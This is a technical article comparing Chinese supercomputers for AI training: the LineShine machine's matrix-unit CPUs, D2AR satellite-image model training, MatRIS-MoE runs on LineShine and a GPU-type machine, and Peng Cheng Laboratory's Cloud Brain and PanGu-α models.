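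Each node can send 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, per second. Each GPU in DeepSeek's cluster exchanged about 40 gigabytes per second with GPUs in other servers, although it had twice the 16-bit peak of a LineShine node. LineShine's bandwidth is more limited over long distances. Dongarra puts the bandwidth between the two halves of the machine at 3.5 petabits per second or more. If every node in one half sent data to the other half, each would get about a fifth of its full speed, much like nodes sending between supernodes on the new Sunway machine.

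### How matrix units in a CPU differ from a GPU

An ordinary vector instruction multiplies two lists of numbers element by element, so two lists of 16 numbers give 16 products. Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) adds an outer-product instruction, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Two lists of 16 then give 256 products, which the instruction adds to a square block of running sums. *SMEPilot* (2026) describes this instruction and the special registers that hold the sums.

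To multiply the two matrices from the TaihuLight example, one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the other with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the unit first multiplies each number in the column (1, 3) by each number in the row (5, 6). This gives a block with rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). It then does the same with the column (2, 4) and the row (7, 8), which gives a block with rows (14, 16) and (28, 32). Adding the two blocks gives the answer, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With larger blocks, the unit reuses each loaded number more often, which makes the method fast.

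SME also exists in Apple's M4 chips and some phone processors. *SMEPilot* shows a design in which several cores share one matrix unit, but Dongarra reports that every LX2 core has its own. Each LX2 core also has a vector unit, called SVE, for work that does not suit the matrix unit, such as the exponentials in a transformer's attention layers.

GPUs contain similar matrix circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, but the rest of the chip differs. *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that CPUs use a lot of chip area for large caches and for predicting which instruction comes next, so that a single chain of instructions finishes quickly. GPUs use more of their area for arithmetic and run many threads at once.

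A GPU is usually a separate device from the CPU. The CPU reads the data, chooses the next operation and sends it to the GPU, and the data often has to be copied between their memories. On LineShine the same cores do both the control work and the calculations. This avoids the copying, but the control work can take time away from the calculations.

Morgan compares the LX2 to Intel's recent server processors, which also have matrix units, and suggests that both are a kind of CPU-GPU hybrid without the graphics functions.

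### A model that reconstructs satellite images

D2AR is meant to reduce the amount of data that satellites send and archives store. An existing compression program shrinks an image to a tiny file, and a large model on the ground reconstructs the image from it. In one example, 652 terabytes of images become 139 gigabytes. So little information remains that the model has to fill in missing detail using what it learned about the Earth's surface during training.

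The reconstruction model is a dense transformer based on the image generator Z-Image and is trained with a method called flow matching. A separate network first turns each training image into a smaller set of numbers. The training program mixes these with random noise, and the model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image. For example, if the correct number is 8 and the noise is 2, the model might receive the midpoint, 5, and should predict the difference, 6. It also receives the compressed file, the location and the date. To reconstruct an image, the model starts from noise and uses its predictions to change it in small steps.

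The model's tokens represent parts of images instead of parts of a text, but training it involves much the same arithmetic as training a dense language model. The results therefore give some indication of how LineShine would handle language models, at least small ones.

### What stood in the way

At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer state of the 6.3-billion-parameter model take up about 100 GB. A cluster of cores has only 36 GB, including its 4 GB of HBM. The team ran one process per cluster, or 16 per node, and divided the optimizer state among the 64 processes of four nodes. This reduced Adam's averages and the master weights from 76 GB to 1.2 GB per process. BaGuaLu's parallel optimizer saved memory in the same way.

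Activations also have to fit in memory, so sequence parallelism splits the tokens of an image across the four clusters on each half of a processor. Each cluster then stores the activations for only a quarter of the tokens.

Memory gets much slower with distance. The team measured these speeds for a single cluster:

| Location of the data | HBM | DDR |
|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 450 GB/s | 125 GB/s |
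| Another cluster on the same half of the chip | 230 GB/s | close to the local speed |
| The other half of the chip | 170 GB/s | 110 GB/s |
| The node's other processor | 45 GB/s | 45 GB/s |

HBM on the other processor is thus ten times slower than local HBM, and slower than local DDR. Tying each process to one cluster keeps most of its data nearby, but the team still had to decide what to put in the 4 GB of HBM.

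They timed the main operations with data in each kind of memory. Moving everything from DDR to HBM cut the backward pass of attention from 38.0 to 19.5 milliseconds, but it cut the forward pass of a linear layer, which is mostly a matrix product, only from 6.2 to 5.4 milliseconds. Linear layers reuse data in the cache, so they depend less on memory speed. In the forward pass, the program therefore keeps only the outputs of attention in HBM. In the backward pass, it puts all new data in HBM, because most of it is needed only briefly. The exception is the weight gradients, which it moves to DDR while the clusters communicate.

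PyTorch's own overhead took up 24.2% of the running time. Before each operation, the framework has to choose the right routine, reserve memory and start the calculation. On a GPU system, the CPU can do this for the next operation while the GPU is still working on the current one. The team created a similar overlap by moving the preparation to a separate thread, which works ahead while the other cores calculate, and this reduced the overhead to 1.9%.

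The available communication libraries handled BF16 data poorly and took little account of the machine's layout. They also made it hard to communicate and calculate at the same time. To address these problems, the team exchanged data through shared memory within each half of a processor, reserved some cores for communication and started each transfer as soon as its data was ready.

They also cut the traffic for the backward pass of attention by about half. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, and compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to use. The tokens are divided among four clusters, which pass the keys and values around a ring in the forward pass so that each cluster receives all of them. In the backward pass, the clusters pass the queries and the gradients of the output around the ring instead of the keys, the values and their related data.

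The largest gain came from rewriting the matrix multiplication code. The team wrote two versions of the innermost routine. One holds a block of 64 rows and streams narrower blocks of 16 columns past it, and the other does the reverse. At each step, 64 + 16 = 80 loaded numbers produce 64 × 16 = 1,024 products, so each number takes part in about 26 products on average. The program chooses a version according to the shape of the matrices and makes the blocks small enough to fit in the cache.

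These are the times for one training step on a single node, for three model sizes. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version of the software | 3 billion parameters | 6.3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's matrix library | 21.56 s | 51.31 s | out of memory |
| Memory management added | 12.74 s | 26.32 s | 37.15 s |
| New matrix and vector routines | 3.57 s | 7.68 s | 10.53 s |
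| Better communication | 3.03 s | 6.12 s | 8.46 s |
| Separate thread for PyTorch's preparation | 2.54 s | 4.98 s | 7.35 s |

The 6.3-billion-parameter model trained 10.3 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Dongarra writes that LineShine's libraries are compatible with PyTorch and help users move existing programs to the machine. D2AR's model ran on one node with the vendor's library, but only at about 2% of peak. Users without the time or skill to rewrite the software might get similarly low performance, although some of D2AR's improvements should be reusable for other transformers.

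### Speed at full scale and the length of training

The full-scale run used 20,480 nodes, about 90% of the machine. It sustained 1.54 exaflops with a weak scaling efficiency of 76%, meaning each node did 76% as much work per second as a node running alone. On 4,096 nodes, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 80% efficiency and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 70%.

Most of the unused capacity was already unused on a single node. The scaling efficiency implies that one node working alone reached about 21% of its 16-bit peak. The team also calculated a speed of 2.16 exaflops, or 22% of peak, for the forward and backward passes without communication or reading data. Even a perfect network would therefore have left almost four fifths of the arithmetic capacity unused. The team suggests some causes in its list of obstacles: training often rearranges data, reads memory irregularly and runs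 many short operations, all of which leave the matrix units idle.

The efficiency also depends on very large batches. Each step processed 252 million tokens, or about 12,300 per node. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the batch along with the number of nodes in their scaling tests. If they had divided a batch of 12.5 million tokens among the same nodes, each node would have done a twentieth of the arithmetic but exchanged just as many gradients, so communication would have taken a much larger share of the time.

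To measure speed, the team ran 20 steps for each configuration and averaged the last ten. At full scale a step must have taken about 6.5 seconds, so 20 steps took a little over two minutes.

A longer run continued training from a checkpoint on global satellite data. After 50 steps on the full machine, the model reached a lower loss than a run on four nodes did after more than 5,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the supercomputer improves the optimization as well as speeding it up.

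The comparison does not really support that. If the load per node was the same in both runs, the four-node run processed about 246 million tokens in 5,000 steps, less than the full machine processed in one step. The full machine processed about 12.6 billion tokens in 50 steps. A model trained on 50 times as much data should have a lower loss, whatever the batch size. A fair test would use the same number of tokens in both runs.

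Those 50 steps took less than six minutes at the measured speed. The paper gives no total training time for the finished models, so it does not show that LineShine can train at this speed for days or weeks. Hardware failures, checkpoints and instabilities late in training, like those of GLM-130B, hardly affect a run of a few minutes.

D2AR goes further than BaGuaLu in testing what its models can do. The team compressed images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites by factors of about 6,000 to 18,000 and compared the reconstructions with those of three existing compression methods. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, the existing methods' reconstructions differed from the originals by 0.45 to 0.65, and the team's by 0.11 to 0.12.

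The pixel values remained inaccurate. For one method, adding D2AR raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.2 to 14.9 decibels, which still corresponds to a typical error of 18% of the full brightness range. The images look right partly because the model adds plausible detail. This could be a problem for scientists who need to measure small changes.

The team also trained a classifier to recognise types of land cover in the reconstructed images. Zhang and colleagues say accuracy fell by about one percent at ten-thousandfold compression. In their results, mean average precision, a standard score for such classifiers, fell somewhat more, from 0.854 to 0.831 at the highest compression and from 0.876 to 0.837 in one of the milder cases. The dataset has only 896 images, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

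### Comparison with GPU clusters

Zhang and colleagues compare D2AR with earlier training runs. The most useful comparison is MegaScale, a system for training language models that the Chinese company ByteDance described in 2024. MegaScale ran on older A100 GPUs, so its result doesn't show what GPU clusters can do now. The speeds per processor in this table follow from the other figures.

| Training run | Model | Processors | MFU | Sustained speed | Speed per processor |
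|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale | language, 175 billion parameters | 12,288 NVIDIA A100 | 55% | 2.17 exaflops | 176 teraflops |
| AxoNN | language, 60 billion | 6,144 NVIDIA H100 | 23% | 1.42 exaflops | 232 teraflops |
| D2AR | satellite images, 6.3 billion | 40,960 LX2 | 15.7% | 1.54 exaflops | 38 teraflops |
| Tabuchi and others | cosmology, 7 million | 16,384 Fujitsu A64FX | 2.0% | 0.002 exaflops | 0.14 teraflops |

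LineShine's nodes had 2.6 times the combined 16-bit peak of ByteDance's cluster but trained only 71% as fast. An A100 did as much useful work as 4.7 LX2 processors. Most of this difference comes from ByteDance's much higher utilisation, and only a small part from the A100's higher peak. Better software could therefore make LineShine considerably faster without new hardware.

The difference in energy use is larger. Dongarra gives the LX2's power as 690 watts at peak FP64 performance, while an A100 draws up to 400 watts. If both chips drew these amounts during training, the A100 did about eight times as much useful arithmetic per unit of energy.

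MegaScale's model was also harder to divide. Its 175 billion parameters need about 2.8 terabytes at 16 bytes each, so ByteDance had to split the layers among many GPUs. D2AR is small enough that its team could leave the layers whole and divide the tokens and optimizer state instead. ByteDance's batch was 12.5 million tokens, a twentieth the size of D2AR's.

However, D2AR did far better than the earlier CPU training attempt listed in the table, which used the processor of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. GPUs also do not guarantee high utilisation. AxoNN reached only 23% on H100s, not much more than D2AR.

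Another of the paper's comparisons makes LineShine look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues list an MFU of about 16% for ORBIT-2, a climate model that ran at 4.1 exaflops on the American supercomputer Frontier. They count 65,536 AMD GPUs, but Frontier has only 37,632, according to Dongarra's figures. Software treats the two halves of each GPU as separate devices, so ORBIT-2 probably used 32,768 whole GPUs. Its MFU would then be about 33%, twice D2AR's.

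Some press reports mistook D2AR's training speed for the capacity of the machine. *China Has Made A Supercomputer Work Without A GPU* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described LineShine as capable of over 1.5 exaflops, a week before the TOP500 list reported its HPL result of 2.198 exaflops. The training speed is a BF16 figure for one program, and the machine's BF16 peak is seven times as high. Reports that LineShine has 2.4 million cores are also wrong, because D2AR alone used 12.45 million.

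### Do we still need GPUs?

In June 2026 the supercomputing researchers Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka circulated a paper called *Do We Still Need GPUs?* According to Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), they argue for a general-purpose CPU with matrix units, a small amount of very fast memory in the same package and a larger amount of ordinary memory. The LX2 follows this design closely. Matsuoka works at the Japanese research centre that runs Fugaku, whose processor he regards as the LX2's forerunner.

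Matrix units and fast memory can be built into a CPU as well as a GPU, and a CPU with both can run a simulation and a neural network on the same data. Dongarra considers this especially useful in science, where the two are increasingly used together. In one LineShine project, for example, an AI model searches among ten trillion possible drug molecules, while slower physical simulations periodically check its predictions. Zhang and colleagues add that CPUs are good at preparing data, managing storage and running programs with many conditional steps.

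Matsuoka also argues that a country can build on this design without NVIDIA's CUDA, because the LX2 uses a standard instruction set and most open AI software runs through frameworks such as PyTorch. He adds that a Chinese supply of HBM would protect such machines from the high memory prices that make GPUs expensive elsewhere.

The performance figures are the main argument against replacing GPUs. The LX2's 16-bit peak is lower than the A100's, a GPU from 2020. Matsuoka concedes that LineShine gains less from mixed precision than GPU machines do, uses more energy per operation than El Capitan, and has HBM that is generations behind the newest. He thinks the machine shows that the CPU approach works at national scale, but not that it is a cheaper way to run AI models.

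Some of this weakness comes from the LX2's purpose rather than from its being a CPU. Its FP64 peak is three times that of an A100, which helps simulations but not training. Designers could instead give a CPU more 16-bit circuits, but that would make it more like a GPU and leave less of the chip for the general-purpose functions that are supposed to be its advantage. The LX2 also lacks the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used to train V3, and supports 8-bit arithmetic only for integers.

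Software is another obstacle. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the maturity of CUDA and its libraries the decisive advantage of NVIDIA's GPUs, even over chips with equal or better specifications. D2AR supports this view, since its team had to rewrite much of the software to raise single-node performance from 2% to 21% of peak. But the obstacle is partly temporary, because others can use good libraries once they are written.

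El Capitan's MI300A chips also avoid copying data between two memories, because their CPU and GPU cores share the same HBM. Scientists can therefore mix simulation with AI without giving up GPU cores.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether scientific computing needs matrix units at all. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), which Matsuoka co-authored, found little reason for the field to adopt them. Traditional simulations spent too little time on matrix products, and it estimated that matrix units would let existing supercomputers do only about 1.1 times as much science.

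LineShine's developers have tried to overcome this by turning other calculations into matrix products. Dongarra reports that their methods can use more than 40% of the matrix units' capacity and make stencil calculations, which update each point of a grid from its neighbours, up to 4.1 times as fast as compiler-vectorised code. These results are for selected routines, and a whole simulation would gain less.

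GPUs may also be able to take over more scientific work. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that GPUs' 8-bit matrix circuits can replace much FP64 arithmetic. The method splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies these and combines the results. This takes many more operations, but AI chips perform 8-bit operations so quickly that the extra work can add almost no time when the chip is waiting for memory anyway. How much overhead the splitting adds is still an open question. If it is low, a science centre would have less reason to choose a processor like the LX2 over an AI chip it was allowed to buy.

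The Shenzhen centre cannot freely import GPUs, so a CPU with matrix units can be worth building even if it doesn't outperform them. D2AR shows that such a machine can train a dense transformer at more than an exaflops, though it needs far more processors and energy than a GPU cluster would.

### No language model yet

Dongarra writes that LineShine supports both training and inference (running finished models), but none of the applications in his report is a language model trained on the machine. His examples come from science and include weather forecasting, drug discovery and a simulation of a brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That simulation imitates signals between nerve cells and has little in common with BaGuaLu's "brain-scale" language and image model.

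D2AR is the closest substitute, because a dense language model of similar size would use the same kinds of layers and much the same matrix routines. It doesn't show how the machine would handle a model too large for a few nodes. A large MoE language model would also need all-to-all exchanges in many of its layers, which D2AR doesn't use. Dongarra's list does include models with billions of parameters that predict the forces between atoms, and one of them, MatRIS-MoE, is an MoE model.

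## MatRIS-MoE: the same model on LineShine and on a GPU machine

MatRIS-MoE, one of the scientific models on Dongarra's list, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports training runs on LineShine and on a second Chinese machine with GPU-type accelerators. Both machines used the same model, training framework and number format, so the results allow an unusually direct comparison of two Chinese designs. The largest version ran faster on LineShine (1.20 exaflops, against 1.05 on the GPU machine) but reached a smaller share of the machine's peak speed (24.4%, against 35.5%).

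### Learning energies and forces

Chemists often use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, to calculate how atoms behave. DFT is accurate but slow. A neural network trained on DFT results can predict new ones much faster, and MatRIS-MoE is about 100 times faster than DFT. *MatRIS* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes its predecessor, which had only about ten million parameters. MatRIS-MoE's training set has 473 million configurations, which are arrangements of atoms in molecules, crystals, catalyst surfaces and porous materials, each with its DFT energy and forces.

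The network treats a configuration as a graph, with an edge between any two atoms within a fixed distance of each other. Most of the computing happens along these edges, so they play the role that tokens play in a language model. A configuration has 7,610 edges on average, and the training set has about 3.6 trillion. An atom's neighbours can be scattered around memory, unlike the tokens in a line of text, which makes fetching their data slow.

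Forces make training more complicated because the program has to differentiate twice. The force on an atom depends on how the energy changes when the atom moves, so the program first differentiates the predicted energy with respect to position. Suppose a network with a single weight w predicts the energy of an atom at position x as w × x². The force is then −2 × w × x, which is −12 if w = 3 and x = 2. If DFT gives −10, the optimizer needs the derivative of the force with respect to w to correct the error. That derivative is −2 × x, or −4, so lowering w by 0.5 changes the force to −10.

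Each training step therefore has four passes instead of two. A forward pass computes the energy, and a backward pass computes the forces. Two more passes carry the errors in the forces and the energy back to the weights. According to Zhou and colleagues, this doubles the arithmetic and memory needed. They also use FP32 throughout, because simulations based on less precise forces can become unstable.

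The MoE layers assign atoms to experts by chemical element, so all iron atoms use the same experts wherever they are. If an atom could switch experts as it moved, the predicted energy might jump.

### The machine called CNIS

The paper calls the GPU machine the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS) and does not name its maker or location. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. The totals in this table follow from the figures for a single processor:

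| | CNIS | LineShine (nodes used) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5,632 | 20,480 |
| Processors | 45,056 accelerators | 40,960 LX2 |
| FP64 peak | 1.5 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| FP32 peak | 3.0 exaflops | 4.9 exaflops |
| 16-bit peak | 21.2 exaflops | 9.9 exaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory per processor | 64 GB at 1,800 GB/s | 32 GB at 4,000 GB/s |
| Network bandwidth per node | 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

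CNIS is probably the Sugon 8000, a supercomputer in Zhengzhou. The newspaper China Science Daily identified it as the Sugon 8000 in November 2026, when a chemistry program that had run on both LineShine and CNIS won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing. The article, *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (Zhao Guangli, 2026), based the identification on announcements by Sugon and other public information. A second article by Zhao, *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026), adds that the winning team developed its program on the Sugon 8000.

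The hardware in CNIS is also consistent with that of the Sugon 8000. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* (2026) reports that the Sugon 8000 has BW1000 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon, with the same amount and type of memory as those in CNIS. Both machines also run software compatible with AMD's GPU tools. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on fusion simulations, gives nearly identical node specifications for "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer", again without naming the maker.

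The cluster's size is harder to match to CNIS. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes a Sugon cluster in Zhengzhou with 60,000 accelerators. The site started trial operation in February 2026 with more than 30,000 accelerators and reached 60,000 in mid-April, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). CNIS's 45,056 accelerators fall between these two counts, so the team may have used the cluster while it was growing, or only part of it.

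### How Janus divides the model

In FP32, a parameter's weight, gradient and two Adam averages take four bytes each, so each parameter again needs 16 bytes. The largest MatRIS-MoE has 11.5 billion parameters and would need 184 GB with Adam, far more than one accelerator holds. Janus, the team's training framework, therefore divides each copy of the model among a group of processes. Each process runs on one accelerator on CNIS or one 38-core cluster on LineShine. The tests used eight processes per group, so each process stores about 23 GB.

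A training step works as follows:

1. An atom's element is known from the start, so Janus can choose the experts for every layer before the main calculation begins. It counts how many atoms each expert will receive.
2. A planner takes the experts in order of load and gives each one to the process with the least work so far. If four experts have loads of 8, 6, 3 and 1, two processes end up with 9 each (8 + 1 and 6 + 3).
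3. Before each layer, the processes exchange their shares of the ordinary weights, so that all of them temporarily hold the complete layer. The weights of an expert go only to the process that will run it, and experts that no atom needs stay where they are.
4. Each process works on its own part of the atom graph. It sends the data of neighbouring atoms to the processes with the right experts and receives the results, using all-to-all exchanges.
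5. The processes then discard the borrowed weights to free memory. They fetch them again for each of the four passes, and combine the gradients only in the last one.

Large graphs can also be spread over several groups. Beyond that, Janus uses ordinary data parallelism.

On CNIS, the team divided the gradients into portions so that the optimizer can apply one portion while others are still being exchanged. For each portion, the accelerators in a rack first add up their gradients. The racks then exchange these sums, and each rack distributes the result among its accelerators. The team also halved the traffic between experts by sending data as FP16 and converting it back on arrival. Atoms of the same element have values of similar size, so Janus uses one scaling factor per element, which loses less accuracy than a single factor for all atoms.

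GPUs have a feature called streams, which lets a program communicate and calculate at the same time. As a substitute on LineShine, Janus assigns 32 of a cluster's 38 cores to calculation and five to communication, and leaves one for the operating system. It also uses the LX2's built-in copying engine to move data from ordinary memory into HBM before an operation and return the result afterwards. While the cores work on one layer, the engine fetches the data for the next. Using the engine raised memory bandwidth by up to 1.4 times compared with copying by the cores.

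In tests on about an eighth of each machine, these and other changes made the largest model 2.9 times as fast on CNIS and 5.0 times as fast on LineShine. The unmodified program had used roughly 13% of peak on CNIS and 5% on LineShine, so tuning narrowed but did not close the gap between the machines.

### Speed on the two machines

The speed tests used a medium model with 2.47 billion parameters (0.56 billion active) and the large model with 11.5 billion (2.89 billion active).

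| | CNIS | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Medium model, speed | 0.75 exaflops | 0.86 exaflops |
| Medium model, share of FP32 peak | 25.4% | 17.5% |
| Large model, speed | 1.05 exaflops | 1.20 exaflops |
| Large model, share of FP32 peak | 35.5% | 24.4% |
| Large model, speed including start-up | 0.76 exaflops | 1.03 exaflops |
| Large model, weak scaling efficiency | 93.8% | 90.3% |
| Large model, strong scaling efficiency | 53.9% | 50.6% |

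Each LX2 processor reached 29 teraflops, compared with 23 for each CNIS accelerator. The percentages, like BaGuaLu's, are upper limits on MFU because the team counted all the operations performed.

The large model ran for 1,000 steps on each full machine. Based on the reported speeds, this took about 65 minutes on CNIS, including 18 minutes of start-up, and 2.9 hours on LineShine, including 24 minutes of start-up. LineShine took longer because it used larger batches and did 3.6 times as much arithmetic per step. Both runs were much longer than D2AR's 20-step speed tests, but short compared with the weeks it takes to train a large language model.

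The weak scaling results are good, but the FLOPS figures may overstate the strong scaling. When the team kept the batch the same and used about eight times as much of CNIS, the large model's FLOPS roughly quadrupled, but the number of edges processed per second only doubled, from 0.80 to 1.63 million. LineShine shows the same pattern. Dividing the graphs more finely may have made the processes repeat some calculations, in which case the real gain for a user is closer to twofold.

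### Which model finished training

Only a small version, with 1.09 billion parameters, of which 0.19 billion are active, completed training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to limits on time and computing power. They used the other two models only to measure scaling. They do not report how long the small model took to train or which machine they used.

MatRIS-MoE was competitive in accuracy with three other universal models. The team compared the four on 20 measures, and MatRIS-MoE was best or tied for best on eight, while UMA, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Meta, was best or tied on nine. MatRIS-MoE did especially well on the relative energies of different forms of ice, with an error of 2.5 kilojoules per mole versus 6.7 for UMA, but its error for the heat capacity of porous materials was almost four times UMA's. Meta trained UMA on 256 NVIDIA H200 GPUs in 21 days, so a competitive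 model of this kind does not require an exascale machine.

According to the abstract, the new system cuts training from weeks to hours, but the detailed figures suggest it would take days for the two models whose speed the team measured. The largest batch on CNIS had about 4,000 configurations, so one pass through the data takes about 118,000 steps. At 2.2 seconds per step, the medium model would need three days. For the large model, the number of edges processed per second implies about a week on either machine. That would still be fast for a model with almost 60 times as many active parameters as UMA.

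Large batches may also affect accuracy. In a test with 1% of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the final energy loss by less than 10%. LineShine's speed tests used batches of up to about 15,000, well beyond that range.

### Why LineShine used less of its peak

The network accounts for little of the gap, since the two machines' weak scaling efficiencies differ by only a few percentage points. Most of the gap is already present in the runs on an eighth of each machine.

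One cause is that six of every 38 LineShine cores do no model arithmetic but are included in the peak figure. If only the other 32 are counted, the large model reached 29% of peak instead of 24.4%, which accounts for about two fifths of the gap. On CNIS, separate CPUs can handle much of the control work.

Memory is another likely cause. A CNIS accelerator keeps all its data in 64 GB of HBM, while a process on LineShine has only 4 GB of it and must keep most data in slower memory. The copying engine hides part of the delay, but only for operations long enough to cover the transfers.

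The gap does not mean that GPU-type machines are always more efficient. Xinzhiyuan's *全国产！超算“诺奖”5年再回中国队* (2026) reports that the prize-winning chemistry program reached 58.9% of LineShine's FP64 peak, twice the share of peak it reached on CNIS. Utilisation depends on how well a program suits a machine and how much work its programmers have put into adapting it.

### From FP32 to 16-bit training

LineShine is faster because it has a higher FP32 peak, but it loses that advantage in the formats that language models use. The LX2's peak only doubles from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic, while a CNIS accelerator's rises sevenfold, from 65.5 to 470 teraflops. CNIS therefore has more than twice LineShine's 16-bit peak. Each CNIS accelerator also has a higher peak than NVIDIA's A100, but only about half that of one of DeepSeek's H800s.

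CNIS might not keep its 35.5% utilisation at 16 bits. To run at full speed, its accelerators need 36 operations per byte of memory traffic in FP32, but 261 at 16 bits. Square matrices would need almost 800 rows and columns to reach the 16-bit figure. Large language models often have matrices of that size, and fewer of the scattered memory accesses that slow down atom graphs. Their utilisation could be higher or lower than MatRIS-MoE's. CNIS would need to reach only 7.3% of its 16-bit peak to match D2AR's 1.54 exaflops on LineShine.

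The MoE layers are also easier to manage than those of a language model. A language model's router usually uses the previous layer's output to decide where to send a token, so Janus could not plan all of that model's layers in advance. A group of eight processes also fits on a single CNIS node or a single LX2 processor. If the team placed the groups that way, the exchanges between experts never crossed the main network, unlike those in DeepSeek-V3's training.

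## From supercomputing centres to state AI computing centres

While researchers were adapting supercomputers to neural networks, the Chinese state also funded AI computing centres, which are data centres filled with accelerator cards. They are called "intelligent computing centres" in Chinese. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) counts 60 of them in 2023, compared with 14 national supercomputing centres.

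The technical case for separate centres is that a supercomputer devotes much of its circuitry to FP64 arithmetic that training does not need, and its users have to write or rewrite much of the AI software. There were also economic motives. Cities hoped that nearby computing power would attract AI companies, and orders from public centres gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Cloud Brain II

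One of the first large state computers for AI is in Shenzhen, the same city as LineShine. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute directed by the computer scientist Gao Wen, used NVIDIA chips in its first Cloud Brain, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. The laboratory built the second with Huawei. Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI* reports that Cloud Brain II started in 2019 with 100 petaflops and was due to reach 1,000 the next year.

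The completed Cloud Brain II has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, 2,048 ordinary CPUs and 64 petabytes of storage, according to Gao's (2020) slides, *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*. Each Ascend 910 has a 16-bit peak of 256 teraflops, so the chips have a combined peak of 1.05 exaflops. The Sunway nodes that BaGuaLu used had five times that combined peak, but Cloud Brain II's users trained their models for much longer.

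### PanGu-α

In April 2021 a team from Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University presented PanGu-α, a family of dense Chinese language models. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three sizes, the largest with 207 billion parameters in 64 layers. The largest model was bigger than GPT-3, and the team believed it was the largest Chinese language model at the time. The design is close to GPT-3's but adds a layer at the top that uses the next token's position to help predict that token.

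The team reduced almost 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1 terabytes by removing advertisements, duplicates and low-quality pages. They also dropped documents containing more than three of 724 listed "sensitive" words. About two thirds of the remaining text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 3.3 terabytes, while an Ascend 910 has 32 GB of memory. The team divided the work among 2,048 chips to suit the speed of the links between them:

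1. The eight chips in a server have the fastest links, so they split individual matrices (tensor parallelism).
2. Sixteen servers in a rack form a pipeline, and each server holds four of the 64 layers. A rack therefore holds one complete copy of the model on 128 chips.
3. Sixteen racks process different text and combine their gradients (data parallelism). These exchanges can overlap with the backward pass, so they can use the slowest links.

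Without further savings, each chip would need 26 GB for its part of the model, leaving little room for activations. The team also divided the optimizer's work among the 16 copies, as BaGuaLu did later. This reduces the requirement to about 8 GB if the master weights and Adam's averages are all divided this way. Recomputing activations during the backward pass saved more memory.

MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, handled most of this. The developers marked how to split each operation, and the software added the necessary communication.

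The largest model trained for 260,000 steps, compared with 500 in BaGuaLu's longest reported run. Halfway through, the team switched from 2,048 chips to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. The loss was still falling at the end, and Zeng and colleagues describe their models as under-trained.

| Model | Training steps | Final training loss | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion parameters | 70,000 | 2.64 | 19.33 |
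| 13.1 billion | 84,000 | 2.58 | 17.69 |
| 207 billion | 260,000 | 2.49 | 15.59 |

Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. All the test text came from Common Crawl, which supplied 63% of the largest model's training mix but only 10% of the mix for the other two models. This gave the largest model an advantage unrelated to its size, though the team concludes from these scores that larger models are better.

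The team tested the two smaller models on Chinese tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The 2.6-billion-parameter model beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model did better than the 2.6-billion-parameter one on most tasks. It answered 31% of general-knowledge questions exactly right, compared with 24% for the smaller model, but scored lower on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 46% compared with 51%.

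The paper includes samples of the largest model's writing but no such scores for it. The team judged about 90% of the model's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable, although its longer answers to questions contained repetition and faulty logic. PanGu-α shows that 2,048 Ascend chips could train a 207-billion-parameter dense model for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that the size was worth the expense.

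### Later models and Cloud Brain III

The laboratory's next large model, PengCheng.Mind, is based on PanGu-α and has 201 billion parameters. On the project page, Peng Cheng Laboratory reported that the model had processed 1.5 trillion tokens and was still training. Outside users could apply to the laboratory for access. According to an earlier page, the work was divided among 48 copies of the model, each with 18 pipeline stages of four chips, for a total of 3,456 chips.

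By the usual rule, training on 1.5 trillion tokens required 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half as much as DeepSeek-V3. At an MFU of 40%, the 3,456 chips would need about two months. No language model with a published record of training on a Sunway, Tianhe or LineShine machine used nearly as much computation. However, the design used it inefficiently. PengCheng.Mind is dense and had been trained on only about seven tokens per parameter, while a common guideline for such models is 20. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, was trained on ten times as many tokens with less than twice the computation.

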